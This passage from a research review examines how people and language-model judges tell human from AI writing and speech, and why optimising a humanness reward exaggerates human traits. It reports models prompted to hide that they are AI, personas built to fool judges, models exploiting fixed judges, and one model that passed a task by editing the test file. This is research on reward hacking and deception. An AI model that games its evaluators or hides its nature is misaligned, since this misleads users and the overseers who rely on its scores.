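People use similar cues in other settings. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) describes readers of health advice who took signs of emotion as evidence of a human writer. In *A moral Turing test*, judges who had to tell people's moral judgements from a language model's also relied on first-person language. They still did better than chance even after the researchers made the model's answers more humanlike, so relying on such a cue does not always ruin a judge's accuracy.

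### Teammates and voices

In the profile experiments, judges knew that some of the texts came from a machine. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested people who did not expect a machine. Groups of three chatted for ten minutes while they ranked survival equipment, discussed a dilemma about a self-driving car or invented a film plot. Some groups included one or two AI agents with ordinary first names. The 786 participants were asked only after the chat to say whether each teammate was human or AI, or that they were not sure.

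Participants called 32% of their AI teammates AI, and 28% of their human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet a statistical model using features of the conversation identified the AI in 95% of the groups of one AI and two people, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. The model did just as well without timing information.

Other things being equal, teammates who used more conversational language were more likely to be AIs, but people were less likely to identify them as AIs. The researchers had instructed the agents to write casually, with contractions, hesitation and occasional imperfections, and the agents appear to have been more conversational than the people they were imitating. Overall, the agents were still rated less human than the human teammates, with an average of 5.1 out of 7 compared with 5.4.

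Participants also misread reply speed. They were more likely to suspect teammates who replied quickly, and words such as "fast" and "script" were typical of their explanations for judging someone to be an AI. But in groups with both human and AI teammates, reply speed did not reliably distinguish the two, and across all the data the AI agents were, if anything, slower.

But even together, the measured features of the conversation predicted people's verdicts barely better than chance. Verdicts were more closely related to how much participants trusted a teammate and how human that teammate seemed to them, but these impressions were almost unrelated to the measured features. This is evidence against the idea that people everywhere share one strong stereotype that a model could learn to satisfy. It may also mean that people who are not looking for a machine during a conversation have little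 basis for a verdict when someone asks them later.

There is much less evidence about voices. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 listeners 16 clips of the openings of scam calls. Two men recorded half of the clips, and a commercial speech program produced the other half from the same scripts. "Human" was the most common answer for six of the eight AI clips, and "AI" was the most common for five of the eight human ones. Listeners said that pauses, stumbles, breathing and words such as "um" sounded human, and that a voice could be too smooth or too flat to be real.

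The researchers wrote the "ums", pauses and repetitions into the scripts, so the people and the machine produced the same ones. These cues therefore could not help listeners tell the two apart in these clips, though they might in unscripted speech. Reading scripted hesitations aloud may also be why the two men sounded artificial. The reported accuracy of 37.5% counts "unsure" as a wrong answer, which makes it look worse than guessing. Sensitivity was about zero, so listeners could not tell the voices apart, but they did not consistently mistake one for the other either.

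### Why typos help some judges and mislead others

Zhao's judges would have done better if they had paid more attention to typos, while the Finnish judges who trusted colloquial language were nearly always wrong. There is no contradiction, because the value of a cue depends on the machine as much as on people. It can be expressed as a ratio:

P(typo | human) / P(typo | machine)

Suppose that 20% of people's messages contain a typo and 2% of a machine's do. A typo then multiplies the odds that the writer is human by ten. If developers train the machine to make typos in 20% of its messages, a typo is no longer evidence either way. If they raise the rate to 40%, a typo becomes evidence of a machine, even though people's typing hasn't changed.

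Zhao's models were ordinary assistants, which rarely make typos, so typos were a valid sign of a human. They were no longer a reliable sign in Human or Not?, an online game that the company AI21 Labs ran in 2023. Players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. They commonly took typos, grammatical errors and slang as signs of a human, but AI21 Labs had trained most of its bots to produce them. Many players also thought that a polite partner was probably a bot. Some pretended to be bots to see how their partner would react, until players learned that someone who talked like a stereotypical bot was probably a person.

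People disagree about whether errors suggest an AI or a human. When Jakesch and colleagues asked judges to explain their verdicts, 7% of the explanations mentioned errors as a sign of AI and 5% as a sign of a human. Some judges attributed errors to a poor machine and others to a careless person. This disagreement probably explains why errors had so little effect on the verdicts overall, and it makes the typo a weaker example of a shared stereotype than the popularity of the idea suggests.

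### Judges who know current models

Some readers avoid misleading cues. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired readers to judge 300 articles, half of them written by AI. On the first 60, four people with little or no experience with language models for writing labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about half of the human ones. Five people who often used the models for writing recognised 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled about 4% of the human ones. These five went on to judge the full set without training or feedback, and their majority verdict was wrong on only one article.

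The inexperienced readers suspected any article with rare words, as the profile judges had, and any with a neutral tone. They also expected people to write more correctly than AI, when the opposite was true. The experienced readers knew which words the models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and recognised stock structures and vaguely optimistic endings.

Yet even one of the experienced readers relied too much on signs of informality, according to Russell and colleagues. This reader had recognised nearly all the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17% of those by OpenAI's o1-pro and none of those that o1-pro had written with instructions to sound human. The other four were still right about these humanised articles at least 86% of the time.

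Five readers is a small sample, and an article of several hundred words contains more evidence than four short chat replies. But Zhao's frequent chatbot users also gave more weight to the right cues. General knowledge of AI seems to matter less. Yan and colleagues found no relationship between AI literacy and accuracy, and technical knowledge did not help the profile judges. Familiarity with how current models write probably helps more. If so, the cues a reward is based on will depend a good deal on whom developers hire as judges.

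### People whom judges take for machines

Judges who expect people to write in a certain way will sometimes mistake those who don't for AI. Players of Human or Not? took their human partner for a bot 27% of the time, close to the rate at which Yan's participants called human teammates AI. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports a higher error rate in a Japanese survey by Zaitsu and colleagues, where participants correctly identified human text only 31.5% of the time, while a statistical analysis of writing style was right 99.8% of the time.

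The earliest close study of people mistaken for machines, *Judgment of the Humanness of an Interlocutor* (Lortie and Guitton, 2011), predates modern language models. It covers contests held between 1992 and 2005 for the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test for chatbots. Nine human participants were each taken for a machine by at least one judge, and the study compared those conversations with the same people's other conversations. When judges took them for machines, they had written fewer words per message (17 on average instead of 21) and used fewer long words and fewer articles such as "the". The number of mistakes did not differ reliably.

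All nine convinced most of their judges that they were human. Judges were also more aggressive in the conversations that ended in a verdict of "machine". Hostile questions may have produced curt replies, or curt replies may have annoyed the judge. There were only 16 such conversations, and the researchers compared many features, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

The length cue later reversed. Short messages made people seem like machines at the Loebner Prize, and longer profiles seemed more human to the judges of GPT-2 and GPT-3. By the time of GPT-4, longer answers seemed artificial. The tasks were different, so this is not a clean comparison. But one would expect such a reversal if people judge humanness by contrast with the machines they know, since those machines changed greatly between the Loebner contests and GPT-4.

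Whether people suspect a writer of using AI also depends on what they believe about the writer. Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, showed participants press releases by invented freelancers and varied the names and photographs. People had written all the texts, but the researchers had made half of them wordier and used rarer words in them. Participants suspected 42% of the supposed men of using AI and 35% of the women. The gap appeared only in the edited texts, so the style seems to have made participants suspicious, and the freelancer's supposed gender seems to have influenced whom they suspected.

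Freelancers with East Asian names and photographs also drew more suspicion than white freelancers (42% compared with 35%), but the difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for writing style. There was no reliable difference between Black and white freelancers. In the experiments on race and nationality, the edited style raised suspicion regardless of who the writer appeared to be. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the wording themselves.

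Most other evidence about who gets mistaken for AI concerns detection software, and the best-known case is non-native speakers of English. Liang (2025), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, describes a test of seven detectors. On average, they wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, but hardly any essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The essays that all seven flagged had more predictable wording than the rest. *Style as a Confound* (2026) cautions that high detector scores for non-native writers could reflect their subject, the conventions of their field or personal habits instead of their command of English.

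Autistic people also report that software and teachers have mistaken their writing for AI output. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI had built for GPT-2. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut all posts to the same length, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap is small, the detector is old, and not everyone who posts in those forums is autistic. No one has tested whether human judges make this mistake more often with autistic writers, although the anecdotes suggest that some do.

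A reward based on judges' verdicts would give low scores to writing by people whom judges tend to mistake for machines. A model trained with that reward would learn not to write like them, even though they are among the people it is supposed to resemble.

### The cues compared

The table compares what each cue indicated about the source with how judges interpreted it. The story answers come from the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the profiles from Jakesch and colleagues, the team chats from Yan and colleagues, and the voice clips from Bhatti and colleagues. The numbers for profiles are odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that the source, or the judges' verdict, was more likely to be AI when a profile had more of the feature, and a ratio below 1 means it was more likely to be human.

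| Cue | Texts | Actual value | Weight given by judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | Story answers, GPT-4 | AI, strong | AI, strong |
| Greater length | Story answers, GPT-5 | Little or none | AI, substantial |
| Greater length | Profiles | None reliable (1.08) | Human (0.90) |
| Typos | Story answers, GPT-5 | Human, strong | Weak |
| Dense punctuation | Story answers, GPT-5 | AI, strong | Weak |
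| Grammatical errors | Profiles | Human (0.85) | AI (1.05) |
| Unusual word pairs | Profiles | Human (0.67) | AI (1.04) |
| Long words | Profiles | Human (0.78) | AI (1.03) |
| Contractions | Profiles | AI (1.13) | Human (0.95) |
| Repetition | Profiles | AI (1.47) | AI (1.08) |
| Nonsense | Profiles | AI (1.23) | AI (1.11) |
| Family words | Profiles | None reliable (1.01) | Human (0.91) |
| First-person pronouns | Profiles | None reliable (0.99) | Human (0.93) |
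| Conversational language | Team chats | AI, strong | Human, weak |
| Quick replies | Team chats | None reliable in mixed groups | AI, weak |
| "Um", pauses and stumbles | Voice clips | None, since the scripts were identical | Human, by listeners' own account |

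## What happens when language models are the judges

Training for judged humanlikeness requires a very large number of verdicts, and people give them slowly. Wang and colleagues allowed human judges about 30 minutes for ten comparisons when checking how well a model imitated particular users. At that pace, 100,000 verdicts would take 5,000 hours. Developers therefore usually get the reward from a language model, as Wang and colleagues did, and the trained model learns to produce whatever the judge model rates as humanlike.

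A judge model may call nearly everyone human, or it may score machines above people. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely when it scores better than the model's other answers, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. A judge that is equally generous to everyone therefore does little harm, unless it gives every answer the same verdict and leaves the model nothing to learn from. But a judge that scores machines above people trains the model to answer less like a person. Most studies report accuracy, which does not distinguish between the two faults.

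### The Paris reverse Turing test

In *When machines judge humanness* (2026), researchers at Paris Cité University had seven language models question hidden witnesses live. The judges were DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 3, Mistral Large 2.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge could ask up to ten questions of its own choosing, then gave a verdict, a probability that the witness was human, and its reasons. The judges asked 1,714 questions in 238 tests, about seven per test.

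In *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test* ("AI Fails the Reverse Turing Test"; Müller, 2026), the witnesses were 20 people and the language models themselves. The models played the witness under two prompts, a minimal one and a structured one. The minimal prompt contained only instructions to hide that they were AI and to communicate as much like humans as possible. The structured prompt added instructions to keep a consistent personality, give short answers that varied naturally, make occasional small language mistakes and be restrained in manner.

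The judges recognised an AI witness in only three of the 98 tests that had one, or 3.1%. The figure of 98 comes from Agarwal (2026), *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*. Müller compares the three with all 238 tests, but in 140 of those the witness was a person, so there was no AI to recognise. These numbers fit a design in which each of the seven judges questioned each of the seven models under both prompts (7 × 7 × 2 = 98) and each of the 20 people (7 × 20 = 140). They also fit the detection rates for the two prompts, which were 6.1% for the minimal one (three out of 49) and zero for the structured one.

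The structured prompt may not have made the models harder to detect. The judges missed nearly every AI witness under either prompt, catching only three in 98 tests. All three were in the minimal-prompt half, but that would happen by chance about one time in eight.

The probabilities matter more for training. On average, the judges gave AI witnesses a 0.88 probability of being human and real people 0.78, a statistically significant difference. Judges that were simply inclined to call any witness human would have given both groups about the same probability. If developers used this probability as a reward, a model would receive 0.10 more reward on average for answering like the AI witnesses than for answering like the people.

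The judges mostly asked the kinds of questions that models answer well. They asked most often about emotions (14%), memory (13%) and behaviour (11%), although the emphasis varied by judge. Claude concentrated on mind and reasoning, Gemini on abstraction and creativity, and GPT-4.5 on social and emotional matters. Jones and Bergen had found that questions about human experiences were among the least useful for human judges.

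The judges most often cited how authentic the witness's personality seemed (26%) and how believable its emotions were (25%). In the few cases where they correctly caught a witness, the main giveaway was how structured and uniform the answers were, and the content hardly helped. The judges may not have reached their verdicts for the reasons they gave. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5's explanations were often wrong about which direction its own cues pointed.

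The score for people is the least reliable part of the result. All 20 were members of the research group, and if each met all seven judges, one person with a terse or unusual manner would have lowered seven scores. Their tests lasted 19 minutes on average, and they rated the questions as moderately difficult (4.65 out of 10). People may well sound less human than usual when describing their feelings to a seventh chatbot. The experiment shows that these judges scored the machines above this group of people, but 0.78 is a poor estimate of how they would score people in general. The judges are also models from 2025, and newer models have done much better on other tests.

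### Generous judges and inverted judges

Earlier models had made the same mistake with written transcripts. In Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), GPT-3.5 was right 31% of the time and GPT-4 36%. Half of the transcripts had a human witness, so a judge that called every witness human would have been right 50% of the time. To score lower than that, both models must have called machines human more often than they called people human. The students who read the transcripts partly shared this mistake. Like both models, they called the best GPT-4 witness human more often than they did real people.

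GPT-4's accuracy rose to 58% when it read the transcripts in series instead of one at a time, perhaps because it could compare the witnesses with one another.

A later experiment can help separate a judge's tendency to call witnesses human from an inability to tell people from machines. In *Judging the Judges* (2025), Rathi, Bergen and Jones had students question witnesses live in 616 games. Fifty other participants from the same population each read 50 of the transcripts, and GPT-4o judged the same sample. The table calculates sensitivity, d′, with Zhao and colleagues' formula, where H is the share of people called human and F is the share of machines called human.

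| Judge | People called human | Machines called human | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students questioning live | 71% | 40% | 64% | 0.81 |
| People reading transcripts | 73% | 47% | 60% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o reading transcripts | 92% | 75% | 49% | 0.73 |

These rates don't clearly support Rathi and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4o is less sensitive than people to the difference between humans and machines. Its sensitivity was about the same as that of the human readers. The gap between its two rates is smaller than theirs, at 17 points compared with 26, but gaps naturally shrink as both rates approach 100%. GPT-4o seems to have done badly more because it answered "human" so often than because it couldn't tell the two apart. Nearly two thirds of the games had an AI witness, so any judge that answered "human" 81% of the time was bound to do badly.

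The most successful persona in this experiment was GPT-4o prompted to write informally and make spelling and grammar mistakes. GPT-4o as a judge called it human 95% of the time, hardly more often than it did real people. Human readers called it human 84% of the time, 11 percentage points more often than they did real people. A reward based on people's verdicts would therefore have favoured this persona over real people more clearly than a reward based on GPT-4o's verdicts.

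GPT-4o's reasons nevertheless point toward the same type of character. It was much more likely than people to cite politeness and perfect grammar as evidence of AI, and an informal tone or humour as evidence of a human. It was also less accurate on longer transcripts, so giving a model judge more text may not make it more reliable.

### Judges of speech

In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with recorded speech. Volunteers from ten countries and regions talked to nine speech systems in English or Chinese, and the researchers discarded recordings in which a system revealed that it was an AI. They added recordings of people talking to each other and of text-to-speech software reading scripted dialogues, some of them slightly altered human conversations and others written by GPT-4o. In an online game, 397 people gave 2,968 verdicts on whether one of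 the speakers was human.

No speech system came close to passing. Listeners called 7% to 31% of a system's dialogues human, depending on the system. Speech is a useful test of model judges because most people could tell the systems from humans. Overall, people were right 73% of the time, while nine AI models that accept audio averaged 45% accuracy.

The average hides very different biases. The next table shows how often each judge called each type of recording human, calculated from the accuracies Li and colleagues reported.

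| Judge | People | Speech systems | Text-to-speech dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human listeners | 70% | 16% | 36% |
| Average of nine AI judges | 62% | 60% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 27% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, audio version | 96% | 73% | 99% |
| Baichuan-Audio | 82% | 85% | 88% |
| SeaLLMs-Audio | 11% | 15% | 27% |
| Voxtral Mini | 51% | 49% | 61% |

GPT-4o labelled almost every recording as human, and SeaLLMs labelled almost every recording as machine. SeaLLMs had higher accuracy (57% compared with 41%) only because two thirds of the test recordings were of machines. A judge that always answered "machine" would have scored 67%, better than any of the nine models, including Gemini at 63%.

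Gemini at least scored people above both types of machine, but seven of the nine judges called the text-to-speech dialogues human more often than they did real conversations. Several of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the 16-point difference for SeaLLMs is not. So a judge can rarely answer "human" and still do so more often for machines than for people. GPT-4o's verdicts would have another problem as a reward. It called 99% of the text-to-speech dialogues human, so a model that already sounded like them would get the same reward for nearly every attempt.

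### Why some judges succeed

Language models succeed most clearly on the paired transcripts of Hager and colleagues, where the judge has to pick the conversation with the human witness. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 78% of the 557 pairs and GPT-5.5 on 76%, while the people who had originally questioned the witnesses were right on only 55%. GPT-5 had also done better than people at judging pairs of written answers. These experiments differ from the Paris test in several ways, and researchers have tested some of the possible explanations for the different results much better than others.

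A forced choice prevents a judge from calling both participants human, but it does not correct a tendency to pick the machine as the human. GPT-3.5 was right on only 40% of Hager's pairs, which is reliably below chance, and GPT-4 was right on 48%. Both models had done worse in the 2024 yes-or-no test, but that test used different conversations. None of these experiments gave the same model the same conversations in both formats, so the effect of the format remains untested.

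Hager and colleagues provide better evidence that newer models are better judges, because they gave every model the same pairs and the same prompt. Accuracy rose from 68% for GPT-5.1 at its higher reasoning setting to 76% for GPT-5.5, and from about 60% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 78% for Opus 4.6. But two recent models, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6, did no better than guessing. Extra reasoning before the verdict made almost no difference to Opus 4.6's accuracy, so its advantage probably comes from what it learned in training.

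The best judges in that experiment were also newer than all the witnesses. Hager and colleagues point out that these judges may have seen text by those witnesses during training. GPT-5 judged answers by GPT-5 successfully, which suggests that a judge needn't be newer than the witness, though a model's own writing may be familiar to it in another way. Testing Opus 4.6 against witnesses released after it would help settle this.

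Even these judges did much worse when the witness had a persona. Opus 4.6 fell from 96% to 59% and GPT-5.5 from 93% to 58%. A model being trained to seem human resembles the witnesses with a persona, so Opus 4.6's 59% is a better guide than its overall 78% to its value as a source of reward.

This is still evidence that not every judge rewards the performed character. On the same pairs, people picked the real person only 40% of the time. A reward based on Opus 4.6's verdicts would slightly favour the real people, while one based on the human judges' verdicts would favour the persona. However, Jones and Bergen chose that persona for its success with human judges. Training against Opus 4.6 would instead reward whatever Opus 4.6 mistakes for human, and several models trained this way have exploited their judges.

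Training the judge itself has the largest measured effect. Li and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-Omni, which judged 42% of the speech recordings correctly. They first trained it to predict people's ratings of 18 traits, including rhythm, stress, filler words, breathing, emotional expression and excessive agreement. A simple classifier, fitted to the recordings' true sources, then combined the predicted ratings into a verdict. This judge was right on 96% of the test recordings and 97% of 192 dialogues from three other collections. The recordings therefore contained plenty of evidence, but the original model used it poorly.

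The results for text are similar. On Hager's pairs, DistilBERT, a small and old language model, reached 78% after training on labelled examples, matching Opus 4.6. A classifier that used only the frequency of words in the witness's messages did no better than chance, so the useful evidence must have been in how the words were combined. In the tests that Antipov describes, simple trained classifiers also beat people on most tasks.

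A trained judge may still recognise only the machines in its training data. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni directly on the verdicts, without the 18 traits, its accuracy rose to 92% on people and 63% on speech systems. But it fell to 10% on text-to-speech dialogues, which were absent from the training data, while the judge with the 18 traits was right on 93% of them. This problem would be hard to avoid when the judge supplies the reward for training another model, because that model's output keeps changing and may soon be unlike anything the judge learned from.

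### Live questioning and model-like text

Rathi and colleagues tested whether people judge more accurately when they ask the questions live, and so can follow up on a suspicious answer, than when they read transcripts. Accuracy was 64% live and 60% from transcripts, a difference that was not statistically significant. In their 2024 experiment, live judges had been 16 points more accurate than readers, but the two groups came from different populations. People who share a background with the original questioner may find that person's questions nearly as useful as their own.

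Researchers have not made the equivalent comparison for model judges, and the result could be different. Hager's models read conversations in which human judges, many of them adversarial, had chosen the questions. The Paris judges had to write their own questions and often asked about feelings. If poor questions caused the failure, the same models should do better when they read transcripts of human questioning, and stronger models might still do badly when they question witnesses live.

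In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) report a small experiment in which people and models judged live in the same conversations. They put 17 people and 19 AI agents into chat rooms of four for three minutes at a time, then asked everyone to name the humans in the room. People's accuracy was 72% and the models' was 47%, and the models again tended to answer "human". Di Maio and colleagues say that only a completely correct list counted, which guessing would achieve one time in eight. That is hard to reconcile with their other finding that only half of the participants whom people named as human were human, so these figures are better for comparing the two groups than for judging either against chance.

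The models had obvious cues. People's messages averaged 5.3 words, while the AI agents' were more than three times as long, and people made about twice as many spelling mistakes. The models evidently used these cues less well than the people did. But they were small (7 to 20 billion parameters), and small models also did badly when reading Hager's transcripts, so their failure is weak evidence about whether live questioning is harder for models in general.

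Finally, models might prefer text like their own and take it for human, though the evidence so far does not support a general preference of this kind. Such a preference would explain why the Paris judges gave machines higher scores, and it would be a serious fault in a reward, because a model in training would gain by staying like other models. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models chose between an AI-written and a human-written literary passage. Without labels, they picked the AI's passage almost exactly half the time. With labels, they favoured whichever passage was labelled human, picking the AI's passage about 40% of the time when the labels were correct and a little over 60% when they were swapped.

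Those models judged literary style, not who wrote the text, so this evidence is only indirect. A judge might have no preference for machine text itself but still favour a feature that is more common in it, as GPT-4 did when it kept choosing the longer answer. To separate these two preferences, researchers could match human and machine texts for length, grammar and tone, then check whether judges still call the machine text human more often.

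## Why maximising a humanness score overshoots human behaviour

Training a model to maximise a humanness score can make it exaggerate human traits for two reasons. The judge may have a mistaken picture of people, which the model learns to match. But even with an accurate judge, maximising the score exaggerates traits. A trait that raises the score of one message usually raises the score of the next, so a model gets the highest average score by showing it in every message.

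### Stereotypes as exaggerated differences

Americans tend to think of Floridians as elderly, although only about 17% of the state's residents are 65 or older. In *Stereotypes*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) explain that the traits that distinguish a group from others come to mind first when people think about it. The largest age group in Florida is 19 to 44, much as in the rest of the country, but older people are more common there than elsewhere.

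They measure how strongly a trait t distinguishes a group G from a comparison group C by the ratio

R(t) = P(t | G) / P(t | C).

A stereotype is a belief about G that gives too much weight to traits with a high ratio. In one version of the model, the believed frequency of a trait is proportional to

P(t | G) × R(t)^θ,

where θ is the strength of the distortion. At θ = 0 the belief is accurate, and as θ grows the most distinctive trait crowds out the others. For judges of humanness, G is people and C is AI.

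On this definition, a stereotype depends on the comparison group. When Bordalo and colleagues showed participants the same group of everyday objects next to different comparison groups, participants' estimates of what the group contained shifted toward whatever distinguished it from the comparison group. Judges' ideas of human writing should therefore change as AI writing changes, which may be why long messages once seemed human and later seemed artificial. The distortion can also be severe when two groups are very similar, because the traits that separate them may be rare in both. Judges' idea of people could therefore become less accurate as AI becomes more like them.

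The definition covers only exaggerations of real differences, so it leaves out some of the mistakes judges make. For example, the profile judges took grammatical errors as a sign of AI, when the errors were more common in human writing. People also don't always exaggerate. Bordalo and colleagues cite many studies that found roughly accurate beliefs about race and gender, and stronger evidence of exaggeration for age and politics. Whether judges hold a stereotype of people therefore has to be measured, but a model can overshoot even if they don't.

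### A perfect judge and a single trait

In an invented example, people use slang in 30% of their messages and a model uses it in 2%. A judge sees one message at a time, half of them from people and half from the model, and knows both rates exactly. The best possible verdicts are

P(human | slang) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.02) = 0.94

P(human | no slang) = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.98) = 0.42.

If developers use these probabilities as the reward, the starting model averages 0.43. A model that imitates people faithfully, using slang in 30% of its messages, averages 0.57, while one that always uses slang averages 0.94.

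The judge has no stereotype, since it correctly estimates that 70% of human messages contain no slang. It also correctly judges whether a message is more likely to come from a person or from the starting model. But a verdict on a single message can't measure whether the trained model uses slang as often as people do.

The same thing happens when a judge compares one message from a person with one from the model. If the judge picks the slangy one and chooses at random when they are alike, a faithful imitator wins half the time, while the model that always uses slang wins 85% of the time. A model can therefore win well over 50% of the time, as GPT-4.5 did, even if judges have an accurate idea of how people and ordinary chatbots write.

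Longer conversations would not help this judge. A person who uses slang in 30% of messages would almost never send twenty slangy messages in a row, but the starting model would be far less likely to do so, so the judge would be almost certain that the writer was human. Real judges might notice something odd, but they would still have to answer "human" or "AI", and constant slang doesn't fit their idea of an AI.

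Maximising the score can also make a trait rarer in the model than it is in people. In this example, people write without slang 70% of the time and the model 98%, so the reward favours messages with slang. Training on that reward pushes the model to write slang-free messages less often than people do. Likewise, if AI is more polite than people, training will make the model ruder than people are.

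### The optimum under a penalty

With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the objective is

average reward − b × KL(new model ‖ starting model),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and b is the strength of the penalty. Write p(y) for the new probability of a message y, p₀(y) for the old one and r(y) for the reward. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one message to another must leave the objective unchanged, so

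r(y) − b × log(p(y) / p₀(y))

has to be the same for every message. Rearranging gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / b),

where ∝ means "proportional to". *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full proof. Training keeps the starting model's habits but multiplies each message's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

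The result is simplest if the reward is the logarithm of the ratio between a message's probability among people and its probability under the starting model. A perfect judge's verdicts contain exactly this information. The optimum is then

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × [P(y | human) / p₀(y)]^(1/b).

With b = 1, the starting model's probabilities cancel and the new model uses slang in 30% of its messages. With b = 0.5, the weight for slang is 0.30² / 0.02 = 4.5 and the weight for no slang is 0.70² / 0.98 = 0.5, so the new model uses slang in 4.5 / (4.5 + 0.5) = 90% of its messages.

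A mistaken judge adds its own error. If it wrongly estimates that people use slang in 60% of their messages, the model matches that stereotype at b = 1. The table shows how the judge's error combines with the strength of the penalty.

| Penalty strength b | Slang rate, accurate judge | Slang rate, judge who believes 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 15% |
| 1.41 | 15% | 30% |
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 99% |

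The two causes have the same mathematical form. With an accurate judge, the optimum under a penalty of strength b equals Bordalo's formula with θ = 1/b − 1, so b = 0.5 gives θ = 1. The model then behaves as someone with a strong stereotype would expect people to behave, even though no one involved in its training held that stereotype. A trained model's exaggeration of human traits therefore doesn't prove that its judge had a distorted picture of people.

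A heavier penalty can offset a judge's stereotype, as the 1.41 row shows. But to choose the right strength, developers would need to know how often people use slang, and with that figure they could train on it directly.

Most humanness rewards are probabilities or ratings, not log ratios, and the usual penalties are weak. Wang and colleagues set theirs at 0.001, as did Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, when they trained a model to write stories. In the slang example, moving from 2% to 100% slang produces a divergence of 3.9. At a strength of 0.001, the penalty lowers the reward by only 0.004, while the perfect judge's verdicts raise it by 0.51.

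*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that, with any penalty, every output the starting model could produce keeps a probability above zero at the optimum. Messages without slang would therefore remain possible, but their probability could become so small that no user would ever see one.

### Goodhart's law

These results are a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. Typos and slang stop being good evidence that a human wrote a text once training makes the model produce more of them.

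*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic machine learning study of this problem. It used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models, the proxies, on its judgments. Optimising against a proxy at first raised the gold reward too, roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the starting model. Beyond some point, the gold reward fell while the proxy's score kept rising.

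Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how that point depends on the judge's training data. In their simplified model, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows as

√(min(K, log M)),

where K is the allowed divergence and M is the number of comparisons the proxy has learned from. Once K is much larger than log M, further optimisation adds nothing and risks making the result worse. They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold reward that each proxy could deliver closely followed the square root of log M. That quantity grows by only about 40% when the number of comparisons rises 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, as it did in their main experiment. Collecting more verdicts is therefore a slow way to make a judge safe to optimise against.

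These experiments treat the gold model's score as the goal, so a perfect proxy would cause no overoptimisation. Training for humanness has a further gap, because when developers train on a model that predicts human judges' verdicts, those verdicts are themselves a proxy for resembling people. Even a model that predicted them perfectly would reward constant slang.

### Fixed and retrained judges

The perfect judge in the slang example fails because it is based on the starting model's habits and isn't updated as they change. Developers can instead retrain the judge as the model changes, using fresh messages labelled by their true source. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced this arrangement, in which one network generates samples and another is trained to tell them from real data. The table compares average scores in the slang example.

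| Model's slang rate | Fixed judge | Judge retrained on that model |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.23 |

The fixed judge's score keeps rising until every message contains slang. If the judge is retrained, the score is highest when the model uses slang as often as people do. For example, when 90% of the model's messages contain slang, the retrained judge gives a message with slang a 0.25 probability of being human and one without slang a 0.88 probability, so training reduces the model's use of slang.

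Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the only solution is for the generator to reproduce the real distribution, at which point the judge's best option is to output 0.5 every time. Reaching this solution requires networks with enough capacity and a judge that is optimal at every step. Damani and colleagues show that the target is the same when the judge's probability is the reward, as in the table. The average reward can't exceed 0.5, and it reaches that value only if the model matches the human distribution of whatever features are available to the judge.

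Retraining can also correct a mistaken judge if the labels show who actually wrote each message. Collecting new verdicts from people wouldn't have the same effect, because they could apply the same stereotype in every round.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that retraining the judge helps. Ye, Dong and colleagues trained small models to answer like GPT-5, using a judge that compared their answers to GPT-5's. When they froze the judge, the model began to exploit it after about 300 training steps, producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that were unlike GPT-5's. With a retrained judge, training remained stable for thousands of steps. The target was another AI's writing, which may be easier to match than the writing of many different people.

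Damani and colleagues found that a retrained judge reversed an exploit. Their model could also pass an arithmetic task by editing the test file, and this cheating became more common around step 30 before falling back to almost nothing. They suggest that the judge had learned to recognise cheating as a sign that an answer came from the model.

In practice, several things keep retrained judges from working as well as they should in theory. The model can swing back and forth if it changes too much between updates. A judge that has just seen the model use slang constantly gives higher scores to messages without it, so a model that maximises that score stops using slang altogether. The next judge then treats any slang as certain proof that a human wrote the message.

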